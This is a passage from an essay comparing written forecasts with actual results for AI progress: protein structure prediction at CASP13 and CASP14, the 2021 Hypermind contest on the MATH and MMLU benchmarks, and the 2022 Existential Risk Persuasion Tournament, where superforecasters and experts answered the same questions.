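DeepMind first entered in 2018, at the thirteenth contest (CASP13), and its first AlphaFold ranked first on the hardest targets. The best models for such targets had scored around 40 in 2016 and now scored more than 60. But AlphaFold produced the best model for only about a third of all targets, and other groups had improved too. In *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the hard targets, described two "huge transformations" in a row, counting the 2016 contest as the first. The published assessment, *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* (2019), also described the gains as building on earlier progress.

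Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had competed with his own program, wrote the most detailed forecast in December 2018. His blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* put AlphaFold's gain at about 1.8 times the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016, or roughly "two CASPs in one". Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had gained almost exactly the average amount. AlQuraishi warned readers to treat these comparisons with great caution, since the average came from only a few contests and the difficulty of the targets varies.

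He then made several forecasts:

- If the trend including AlphaFold continued, researchers might solve the problem "in terms of gross topology" in two more contests, or four years, with a mean GDT_TS of about 85. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs.
- Something like a solution to the overall-fold problem was conceivable within about five years.
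- Predicting a structure from one sequence alone, without related proteins to compare, could be 20 years away.
- DeepMind's gain might not repeat itself, because a company with its engineering skill joins the field for the first time only once.
- Academic groups should improve substantially "in fairly short order", because about half of AlphaFold's gain came from simple ideas that they could copy.

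None of these came with a probability. The first has a number and a date, so it is the easiest to check.

### The 2020 result

At CASP14, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones, 25 points above the next best group. AlQuraishi's second essay, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), reports that AlphaFold 2 had the best model for 88 of 97 targets. Only five of its 93 models scored below 70. Two of those were models of structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, which is sometimes used on floppy proteins without one definite shape, and the other three were models of parts of larger complexes.

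Easier proteins don't explain the rise in scores. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* (2020), a doctoral student's account of the conference, reports that the assessors judged the 2020 targets the most difficult so far. AlphaFold 2's lead over the other groups is further evidence, because they worked on the same proteins.

The assessors saw the scores before they knew which groups had earned them. At an online meeting in August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, said that group 427 was either close to solving the folding problem or had cheated somehow. Andrei Lupas, another assessor, proposed testing the group on a protein whose structure his laboratory had been trying to solve for almost ten years, a receptor in the cell membrane of a microbe. The laboratory had X-ray data from crystals of the protein, but such data record only how strongly the crystal scatters the rays in each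 direction. To reconstruct the structure, researchers also need the phases of the scattered waves, which they can estimate from a sufficiently accurate model of the protein.

AlphaFold 2's model scored about 80, and Lupas's team quickly solved the structure with it. Nobody knew the structure beforehand, so DeepMind couldn't have copied it. The next best models scored about 55. They had the right overall fold but too many local errors to be much use in solving the structure, so the difference between 55 and 80 mattered in practice. Henning Tidow's laboratory had spent about two years on a different membrane protein and solved it within hours using DeepMind's models.

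### Written forecasts and remembered ones

AlQuraishi based his forecast of 85 by 2022 on a trend for the hardest targets. AlphaFold 2 passed that score two years early, with a median of 87.0 on those targets in 2020. A straight line from about 60 in 2018 to 85 in 2022 gives about 72 for 2020, roughly 15 points below AlphaFold 2's median.

AlQuraishi's words and his number, however, described different levels of accuracy. In his 2020 essay he put correct gross topology at a GDT_TS of about 50, not 85. The CASP organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, judged that most targets had met that standard in 2018, when the trend line for the best models was above 60 even on the hardest proteins. A bet on his wording could therefore have ended in a dispute over whether he had predicted the event two years too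 late or had predicted something that had already happened.

After the 2020 result, some people on Twitter quoted AlQuraishi's 2018 post as a correct prediction. He disagreed, writing that in 2018 he had expected a median error of 4 Å by 2022, whereas DeepMind had reached 1.6 Å in 2020. He had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s, though he acknowledged that he had never written this down. His refusal of credit makes his account somewhat more trustworthy, but he seems to have remembered his forecast as more pessimistic than it was. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, a score of 80 corresponds to an error of about 2.5 Å and a score of 90 to about 1.5 Å, so the 85 he wrote in 2018 corresponds to about 2 Å, not 4 Å.

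| Expectation | When it went on record | Compared with the result |
|---|---|---|
| CASP organisers: atomic accuracy will require physics-based refinement | 2008 | Wrong |
| AlQuraishi: mean of about 85 in four years if the trend continues | December 2018 | Two years too late |
| AlQuraishi: a solution to the overall fold conceivable within about five years | December 2018 | Right, but "conceivable" is hard to get wrong |
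| AlQuraishi: perhaps 20 years for prediction from a single sequence | December 2018 | Still open after AlphaFold 2 |
| AlQuraishi: academic groups will improve soon | December 2018 | Right |
| AlQuraishi: most targets above 90 only in the late 2020s | December 2020, from memory | Roughly a decade too late |
| Venki Ramakrishnan: many in the field would have said decades later | November 2020, after the result | No forecast to check |

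The first row is the assumption behind a category for refining rough models, which the CASP contest added in 2008. Its organisers assumed that methods which learn from known structures could not reach atomic accuracy without simulating physical forces. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this was incorrect. No refinement in the 2020 contest came close to the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 reached directly. The assumption was widely shared and dates from 2008, but it concerned how the problem would be solved, not when.

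Academic groups improved, as AlQuraishi expected. By 2020 more than half of the entries used some form of deep learning. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reports that Baker's new system borrowed some of DeepMind's 2018 ideas but still finished a distant second. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the other groups had by then overtaken the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi was wrong to doubt that DeepMind could repeat its gain, since its second gain was larger.

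After the result, Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, made the best-known statement of surprise. DeepMind's announcement quotes him as saying the advance came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted", but it names none of those people and cites no earlier forecast. Moult also said afterward that he had wondered whether anyone would ever get there, and Lupas and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no one had been prepared.

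Some of the evidence for surprise is stronger. The Oxford student had chosen to write a doctorate on structure prediction, believing that a solution was still several years away, and after the result thought a change of topic might be necessary. The student committed to the doctorate before the result, though the reason for choosing it appeared in print only afterwards. Grishin suspected cheating in August 2020, before the public knew anything about the result. Both cases suggest that well-informed people thought such a result very unlikely in 2020, but neither shows when they expected one.

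Few if any researchers other than AlQuraishi seem to have published a forecast with both a number and a date between CASP13 in 2018 and CASP14 in 2020, and his was two years off. AlphaFold 2 did surprise researchers, but there are too few forecasts to tell how much it surprised the field as a whole. The claim that researchers had expected the problem to take decades depends on recollection. The closest written forecast is AlQuraishi's 20 years, but that was for prediction from a single sequence, and AlphaFold 2 needed related sequences.

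The choice of trend also helps explain how people could sincerely hold either view. If AlphaFold's 2018 gain of about 20 points equaled 1.8 ordinary contests of progress, one ordinary contest brought about 11 points. The further 27 points in 2020 then equal about two and a half contests, or five years of progress, which is below the ten years at which AI Impacts starts counting a discontinuity. Someone who remembered the flat decade before 2012 would have used a rate close to zero, which would make the jump equal to many decades of progress.

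Crowd forecasts don't show what people expected before the result. Metaculus has a question on whether a breakthrough in protein structure prediction will come before 2031, but its 99% forecast in 2025 reflects the result itself. The crowd's expectations had moved far by the time of *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), a December 2021 Metaculus question about the next contest. Its 127 forecasters put the chance at 90% (Alphabet owns DeepMind), but no Alphabet company won. The forecast earned a log score of −3.3 bits, only slightly better than that of the superforecaster who had given AlphaGo a 5% chance against Lee Sedol. Both forecasts were overconfident, but this one overestimated the company.

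### What DeepMind changed between the two versions

The first AlphaFold worked in stages, each of which passed its result to the next.

1. It collected related sequences from other species and lined them up in a table, a multiple sequence alignment.
2. It summarised the table in statistics that showed which pairs of amino acids tended to mutate together.
3. A neural network used these statistics to predict, for each pair, a probability for every possible range of distances between them. Earlier methods had mostly predicted only whether two amino acids touched.
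4. The program turned the probabilities into a smooth function that was lowest where the distances were most plausible. Starting from a rough shape, it adjusted the chain step by step until it reached a minimum.

AlphaFold 2 replaced most of this. DeepMind gave few details at the contest, so early accounts, including AlQuraishi's, are partly guesswork, but they describe the same main changes.

The network now takes the alignment itself as input instead of summary statistics, and it uses attention, a technique that lets a network learn which parts of its input matter most. It estimates how the amino acids relate to each other from the sequences it selects, then uses that estimate to select the next sequences, and the two improve each other over many rounds. The full alignment retains patterns that appear only in three or more amino acids together, which pair statistics discard. The approach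 also helps with proteins that have few known relatives, on which older methods did poorly.

The network then builds and refines a three-dimensional structure, using a module that treats a protein the same way however it is rotated. AlphaFold 2 can also use known structures of similar proteins as input. A short calculation with physical forces makes small corrections to the final model, but it does not do the folding.

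The third change is in training. In the first AlphaFold, the network learned to predict distances, and a separate procedure did the folding. The predicted distances could contradict each other, so that no real shape would satisfy all of them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 end to end, using the error in the final structure to adjust every part of the network, so the network learns whatever improves that structure.

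AlphaFold 2's jump looks more method-driven than AlphaGo's. The training structures were public, and DeepMind used 128 cores of Google's specialised chips for a few weeks, which was a lot by academic standards but modest beside other large AI models of the time. The older measure of progress, precision on contacts, had also barely improved, with a best score of 75.1% in 2020 against 74.4% in 2018, although the predictors now needed fewer related sequences. But data and scale still mattered. DeepMind needed decades of public laboratory work to train on, and AlQuraishi thought its engineers' ability to test many ideas quickly was one reason for its success.

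End-to-end training, one of the main ingredients of AlphaFold 2, was already public in 2018. AlQuraishi had built a program that used it, and John Ingraham and colleagues had built another. AlQuraishi's entry did badly at the 2018 contest, and he later wrote that relying on a single sequence or limited evolutionary information may have been a strategic mistake. The contest's scores gave little reason to think that end-to-end training would soon win. AlQuraishi's condition of "new conceptual breakthroughs" allowed for this kind of change, but he gave no probability for it.

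### What remained unsolved

AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape of a single protein chain, and only with the help of related sequences. Many proteins work in groups, and the 2020 contest showed little progress on predicting how chains fit together. One of AlphaFold 2's worst results was for one part of a bacterial flagellum, a 52-part assembly whose parts distort each other. The organisers hadn't told participants about the neighbouring parts, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues did not count this as a failure of computation.

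The program also did not show how a protein moves, how it binds to drugs, DNA or RNA, or what path it takes as it folds. The last of these is the literal folding problem, and AlQuraishi wrote in 2020 that solving it might take five, ten or a hundred years. He expected protein complexes to be easier than single chains had been, and thought most of the other gaps had become engineering problems, which competent experts know how to approach even if the work is long.

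Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that AlphaFold variants and related methods dominated most areas by the 2024 CASP contest. They write that the question in early contests was whether the methods were useful at all, while in recent ones it is mostly how close researchers are to not needing experiments. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment*, the 2026 round, tests predictions of RNA and DNA structures and of molecules that take more than one shape.

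## The 2021 forecasting contest on the MATH and MMLU tests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, and his research group offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. Entrants had to submit a full probability distribution for each benchmark and deadline, whereas most forecasters of Go and protein structure had given no probabilities. At the first deadline, in June 2022, two of the four scores fell outside the crowd's 90% interval. One of these, the score on a test of competition mathematics, was about four times the crowd's median forecast.

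### The contest and its four benchmarks

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for four questions about the best score credibly reported by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two further questions, about how much computation different countries and organisations would use, brought the total prize money to $30,000. Entries closed at the end of September 2021.

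Two of the benchmarks test language models, programs trained to predict text. MATH contains problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and the model must work out each answer instead of choosing from a list. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, while the best model scored about 7% when the test came out in early 2021. The test's creators, who included Steinhardt, found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. They concluded that, if this continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as scale.

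MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. Guessing scores about 25%, and an expert in each subject would score about 90%. The best score when the contest opened depends on which results are counted. Planned Obsolescence uses 44%, from OpenAI's GPT-3 after it had seen only a few examples, but a leaderboard that Steinhardt later copied also lists a version of GPT-3 with extra training at 53.9%.

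The other two benchmarks are visual. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how often a program correctly labels small pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Something Something v2 tests whether a program can recognise actions in short videos.

The crowd expected progress on MATH to speed up. Its median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. This pace startled Steinhardt, who wrote at the time that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. He called 80% by 2028, which seemed to follow from the crowd's trend, "wild". Eli Lifland, then among the top ten on Metaculus' overall leaderboard, predicted slower progress than the crowd on all four benchmarks and thought Steinhardt was deferring to the crowd too much.

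### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Crowd's median | Result | Result minus median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far upper tail of the crowd's forecasts. Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The two image results differed from the median forecasts but fell within the 90% intervals, and progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than the crowd had expected.

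If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the four results independent, the chance of two or more falling outside a 90% interval would have been about 5%. But both misses came from large language models in the same year, so they are weaker evidence of poor calibration than two independent misses would be. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence than the number of misses.

Google published the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the crowd's 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but its later forecasts would have looked little better. The score was more than twice the crowd's median for 2023 and almost equal to its median for 2025, so Minerva reached that level nearly three years earlier than the crowd expected. The jump can't be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, because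 MATH was only sixteen months old and had almost no earlier trend.

The crowd's MMLU forecast proved too low much sooner. DeepMind's language model Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, already above the median forecast for the following June. Its successor, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022 with a quarter as many parameters (adjustable numbers). DeepMind had found that, for a given amount of computation, a smaller model trained on more text beats a larger one trained on less. The gain on MMLU therefore came mostly from more efficient scaling.

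### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Google's researchers started from PaLM, the company's large language model, and did three things to improve its mathematics.

1. **Mathematical text.** They trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Earlier collections of web text had often filtered out formulas, so other models had seen few of them.
2. **Step-by-step reasoning.** They showed the model a few worked examples, which led it to write out intermediate steps before its answer. This technique is called chain-of-thought prompting.
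3. **Majority vote.** They had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common final answer. This works because wrong solutions tend to give many different answers, while correct solutions agree.

Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, which he posted in July 2022, quotes enough figures from Google's paper to separate some of these effects. Google had trained a smaller and a larger Minerva, and the figures imply roughly these scores on MATH:

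| Model | One attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 62 billion parameters | 28% | 43% |
| 540 billion parameters | 33% | 50.3% |

Making the model almost nine times larger added 5 to 7 points, while voting added 15 to 17. Even without voting, the smaller model scored more than twice the crowd's median forecast. It had about a third as many parameters as GPT-3, so model size can't explain the rise from 7% to 28%.

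The figures don't show how much the mathematical text, the step-by-step prompts and PaLM's better general training each contributed. Step-by-step prompts had raised PaLM's score by about 40 points on GSM8K, an easier set of word problems, but by only 5 to 25 points on other tasks. Two of Minerva's improvements also partly resemble scaling, because extra text is extra data and voting uses more computation on every problem. Still, most of the jump came from techniques that nobody had combined on this test.

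MATH's creators were therefore right that scale alone would not be enough, but the better methods arrived within sixteen months and were fairly simple. Hypermind's contest rules had already allowed for one of them by letting a model use scratch space before answering.

### Did the contest's design cause the miss?

The contest had weaknesses that might excuse the forecasters. On some questions, Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Lifland wrote in 2021, before anyone knew the results, that these limits made everyone's forecasts much narrower than they should be.

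The cap on spread probably mattered for MMLU. After the results came in, Lifland estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU score would have been inside his 90% interval without the cap. For MATH he hadn't reached the cap. He would have given high scores more weight if the interface had let him combine several curves, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. The cap also doesn't explain why the crowd's median for MATH was only 12.7%.

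Between 60 and 70 people forecast each benchmark, and the pay was low, at about $80 per person for all four years, or $20 per question. The prize pool was fixed, so sharing a good argument helped competitors, and Lifland noted that participants discussed their reasoning very little.

A separate forecast helps to test both excuses. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using a tool that allowed a distribution of any shape. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they gave roughly a 25% chance that the record would be higher even by 2026. Spread evenly over four or five years, that is 5% or 6% a year, and they would presumably have given the first year less. Their implied log score for a result above 50% by June 2022 is therefore about −4 bits at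 best.

That is probably better than the Hypermind crowd did, but well-paid specialists who could choose any distribution still expected such a score to take years. Samotsvety and Lifland are not fully independent checks, because Lifland describes Samotsvety as his own team in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (July 2022).

Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. A participant who commented on *ai forecasting two years in* recalled that Hypermind plotted the current score beside each question, and suspected that this had pulled uninformed forecasters downward. Nobody compared forecasters who saw the plot with those who didn't. The crowd's MATH forecast for 2025 was more than seven times the displayed score of 6.9%, which suggests that anchoring was not very strong over longer periods. It remains plausible for the first-year forecast,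 whose median was less than six points above the displayed score.

Hypermind had some professional forecasters, but anyone could enter the contest, so accounts that describe the participants as superforecasters, as Planned Obsolescence and others often do, overstate their record. Steinhardt later said that the entrants seemed not especially good at AI questions or weren't trying hard enough. Lifland missed badly on two benchmarks and still came 70th out of 146, so most of the others must also have done poorly on the same questions.

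AI researchers might have done no better than the forecasters. Steinhardt thought the median researcher would have predicted less progress, because he had done so himself and his students considered him more optimistic than most of the field. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. But he had no forecasts from other researchers to check this against, so his impression is weak evidence.

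Lifland blamed his own reasoning more than the interface. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew attention to language models, and had given too little weight to how fast scores on new language benchmarks usually rise. On SuperGLUE, for example, models passed human performance within about a year and a half.

Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He thought forecasters should have given more than a 5% chance to a MATH score as high as 80%, though he admitted he had the benefit of hindsight. A forecaster can reason this way without guessing which new technique will work, just by noticing that few people have tried the test and that scores on similar tests have often risen sharply soon after the tests were published.

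### Steinhardt's forecast for the second year

After the first results, Steinhardt encouraged researchers to put their own forecasts on record. He published his in July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group. For MATH they looked at the next twelve months in several ways:

1. **The trend.** The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that rate it would reach 85% in June 2023. Progress on new benchmarks usually slows after the first leap, so Steinhardt guessed that it would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.
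2. **The available improvements.** Minerva's smaller model reached a correct solution in at least one of 256 attempts on 68% of the problems, far more often than majority voting picked the right answer. A better way of choosing among attempts could therefore add a lot. Together with longer training and better prompts, Steinhardt put the median gain at 21 points, if a large organisation tried. This also gave 71%.
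3. **The chance of no progress.** He counted six major language model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. After also considering work aimed at mathematics, he gave a 12% chance of no significant progress.

He combined these estimates and raised the result slightly towards the Metaculus crowd's forecast. His final median was 73%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%.

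For MMLU he noticed that two existing models had different strengths. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A single model with both strengths would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

which would bring the record to 74.2% without any new idea. He then added further gains from the trend and from general improvements, allowed for the chance that no new record-setting model would appear, and settled on a median of 82%.

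The table compares the medians Steinhardt recorded in July 2022 with the results a year later. Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August to revise their forecasts.

| Forecaster | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | Close to 82% |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. He judged the Metaculus crowd's forecasts slightly better than his own because the crowd had expected a little more progress and he had underestimated progress on MMLU.

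Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. Its July median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had calculated from existing models, and he had publicly called it too low a month before forecasting closed. The forecasters had time to respond to his argument, but the 86.4% result still fell far outside their distribution. A commenter on his review asked whether the combined forecast still included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated. If it did, those old forecasts could explain part of the miss.

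OpenAI's GPT-4 set the MMLU record. The commenter who had raised the question of anchoring said he had declined to forecast MMLU because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. This is a general problem with forecasting AI records, because a company may already have the result while outsiders are still guessing.

Metaculus users kept revising their forecasts after July 2022. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the distribution shown beside the 2023 result has a median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%, so the actual 69.6% was slightly below the middle half of the forecast. Users had apparently raised their median by about two points, away from the eventual result. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the median was 86.6% and the middle half ran only from 85.6% to 87.9%. This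 narrow range suggests that users made those forecasts after OpenAI had published GPT-4's score, so they are weak evidence of foresight.

### Where the gain to 69.6% came from

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI set the new MATH record by training GPT-4 further on mathematics. Steinhardt compared their work with the improvements he had listed a year earlier, and guessed how much each had contributed.

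| Source of the gain | Steinhardt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and training text | +4 points |
| Larger model than Minerva | +5 points |
| More general training text | +2 points |
| Training on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 points |
| Less training on mathematical text than Minerva | −1 point |
| Total | +18 points |

The actual gain was 19.3 points, slightly more than the sum of his estimates. The first three rows are forms of scaling and account for 11 points, so the second year's progress depended more on scaling than Minerva's jump had.

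The largest single estimate, for the gain from training GPT-4 on its own solutions, is also one of the least certain. Lightman's team had GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions and trained it on those that reached the right answer. Their only aim was to get solutions in a consistent format. Steinhardt inferred that the training also improved accuracy, because another group had used a similar technique to raise a model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. The estimates for model size and training text are guesses too, since OpenAI had released few details about GPT-4.

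Steinhardt expected only some of the improvements on his list to happen, but most did. He forgot that larger models usually train on more text, and that a new model might be worse than the old one in some respects. On MMLU, he correctly predicted that general scaling would provide most of the gain, though he somewhat underestimated how much.

His forecast also benefited from a ruling about which results counted. Lightman's team raised the score by about 10 more points with a better method than majority voting for choosing among solutions, but this result did not qualify because the method had used training data that the rules excluded. Steinhardt was the judge for ambiguous cases, and he had admitted when he made his forecast that judging his own question was "a bit sketchy". But the higher score, about 80%, would also have been within the range he expected, since his 80th percentile was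 84%.

Steinhardt acknowledged that two good forecasts in one year are little evidence of skill. They do show that an hour of informed discussion could produce a distribution wide enough to allow for a 19-point rise in the MMLU record in one year. Steinhardt also concluded that researchers predict better when they write down numbers than when they talk in hallways. He had an advantage over most forecasters, though, because he moved his estimate towards another crowd's.

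### How the 2024 and 2025 questions ended

Metaculus had copied Hypermind's questions for 2023 to 2025, with the same rules, but was slow to resolve the later ones. In October 2025 it still had not resolved its MATH question, which had closed to new forecasts four months earlier. Its MMLU question was still unresolved in November.

Other sources show roughly how the forecasts turned out. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best result by 1 January 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%. The best score by June 2025 would be at least that high, provided the result also met Hypermind's rules, which did not mention the calculator ban that applied to Barnett's question. Hypermind's 2021 crowd had given a median of 52% for June 2025, which Steinhardt thought remarkably high, with an interval of about 40% to 60%.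 On that basis, the median was at least about 43 points too low, a larger error than in the first year.

The Metaculus forecasts from July 2022 were much closer. Their medians for June 2025 were 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU. The MATH median was about 7 points too low, or slightly more if the record rose again in the first half of 2025. The MMLU median looks about right, since *Humanity's Last Exam* reported in January 2025 that language models were scoring over 90%. But the Metaculus users had an easier task than Hypermind's 2021 crowd because they already knew about Minerva and Chinchilla. The records were already 50.3% on MATH and 67.5% on MMLU, which also left less room for another jump.

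## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In July 2022, while Steinhardt was grading the first Hypermind forecasts, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were forecasting scores on MATH and MMLU. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Most of the questions concerned threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and many won't have answers for decades, but the questions about AI benchmarks had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions, so we can compare the two groups' forecasts, which the Hypermind contest didn't allow.

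### How the tournament worked

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, partly because forecasters learn so slowly whether they were right. The institute therefore combined forecasting with debate. It recruited 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Most of the experts worked in universities, research laboratories and think tanks. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute reverses the numbers of superforecasters and experts, but it also reports answers from 88 superforecasters to a single question, so there must have been more than 80 superforecasters.

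According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster group later merged with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. The tournament had 59 questions, which the institute counts as 172, presumably because it treats each deadline as a separate question.

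The organisers paid prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For deadlines after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say, and earn more for closer predictions. This rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, even if those opinions are wrong. Superforecasters did better at it than experts, but only because they were better at predicting each other. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. The benchmark questions had early deadlines and didn't depend on this method.

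The tournament was meant to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce an agreed answer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

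### Minerva and the first round

Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH on 30 June 2022, as the tournament was getting under way. The superforecasters' 95th percentile in their first-round forecasts for 2024 was 55%. That was 48 points above the old record of 6.9%, a generous allowance for two and a half years, but Minerva had already gained 43 of those points.

The typical first-round forecast dates from July, so the new record was already public when many superforecasters submitted their forecasts. Someone who knew about it is unlikely to have given a further gain of five points by the end of 2024 only a 5% chance. The superforecasters had probably missed the news, and Steinhardt acknowledged that some of them may have run out of time. The AI experts' first-round forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva.

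By the final round, which most people completed around October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a lot. A published score changed participants' minds far more than the debates about long-term risk did. One participant cited Steinhardt's review of the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

Even the revised forecasts soon looked low. In August 2023 Steinhardt compared them with the Metaculus crowd's latest forecast for 2024, which the crowd had made with an extra year of news.

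| Forecaster | Metaculus' chance that MATH would exceed their 95th percentile | The same for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

If Metaculus was right, both groups set the upper ends of their ranges too low. Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as the experts' (80.7% against 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, while theirs was 95%. Metaculus gave only a 7% chance that the record would exceed 97.5%. Steinhardt credited the difference to practice, since most novices underestimate how wide a 90% or 95% range has to be.

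### The four AI results

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reported the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

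| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The groups differed most, in relative terms, on the Olympiad, where the experts' probability of 8.6% was nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these have log scores of −3.5 and −5.4 bits respectively.

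### How to read these percentages

The institute's summary doesn't give the formula behind the table, but the form of the forecasts shows roughly how such a number comes about. Participants didn't name a single score. They gave percentiles of a distribution, for example the values they considered 5%, 50% and 95% likely not to be exceeded. A curve through those points gives F(y), the probability of a result of y or lower. No exact score has much probability on a scale with hundreds of possible values, so the natural calculation adds up everything at least as high as the actual result:

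1 − F(y).

For the Olympiad, where forecasters gave a distribution over years, the equivalent is the probability of 2025 or earlier.

The experts' median forecast for the MATH record in 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. At the start of 2025, the record on the Metaculus question that banned calculators was 94.8%. The experts' forecasts imply a probability of a little over 5% for a score at least that high, not 21.4%. One possible explanation is that the institute accepted a lower score. If the upper half of the experts' distribution followed a normal curve, a record of about 87% would produce 21.4%.

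Another is that it averaged the individual experts' probabilities, whereas the group's 95th percentile is the median of their answers. If three experts gave the result probabilities of 2%, 5% and 57%, the median is 5% but the average is 21%. In either case, the table is better evidence of the direction and rough size of the errors than of exact probabilities.

It also matters what to compare these numbers with. A probability of "this score or higher" isn't a grade out of 100. A forecaster who always expected far too much progress would get close to 100% on it. For a well-calibrated forecaster the results spread evenly over the percentiles, so the probabilities average 50%. Over four independent questions, the chance that such a forecaster would average a or less (for a up to 25%) is

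(4a)⁴ / 24.

This comes to about 1 in 1,000 for the superforecasters' 9.7% and about 1 in 25 for the experts' 24.6%. The evidence against both groups is weaker than that because, as in the Hypermind contest, the misses had a common cause in the rapid improvement of language models.

Vox's 2025 article on the tournament was headlined "A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress ..." "Wrong" is a fair description of the superforecasters' forecasts for MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad, but it is too harsh on the experts' QuALITY forecast, since 43.5% is close to what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect.

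### Why the superforecasters expected less

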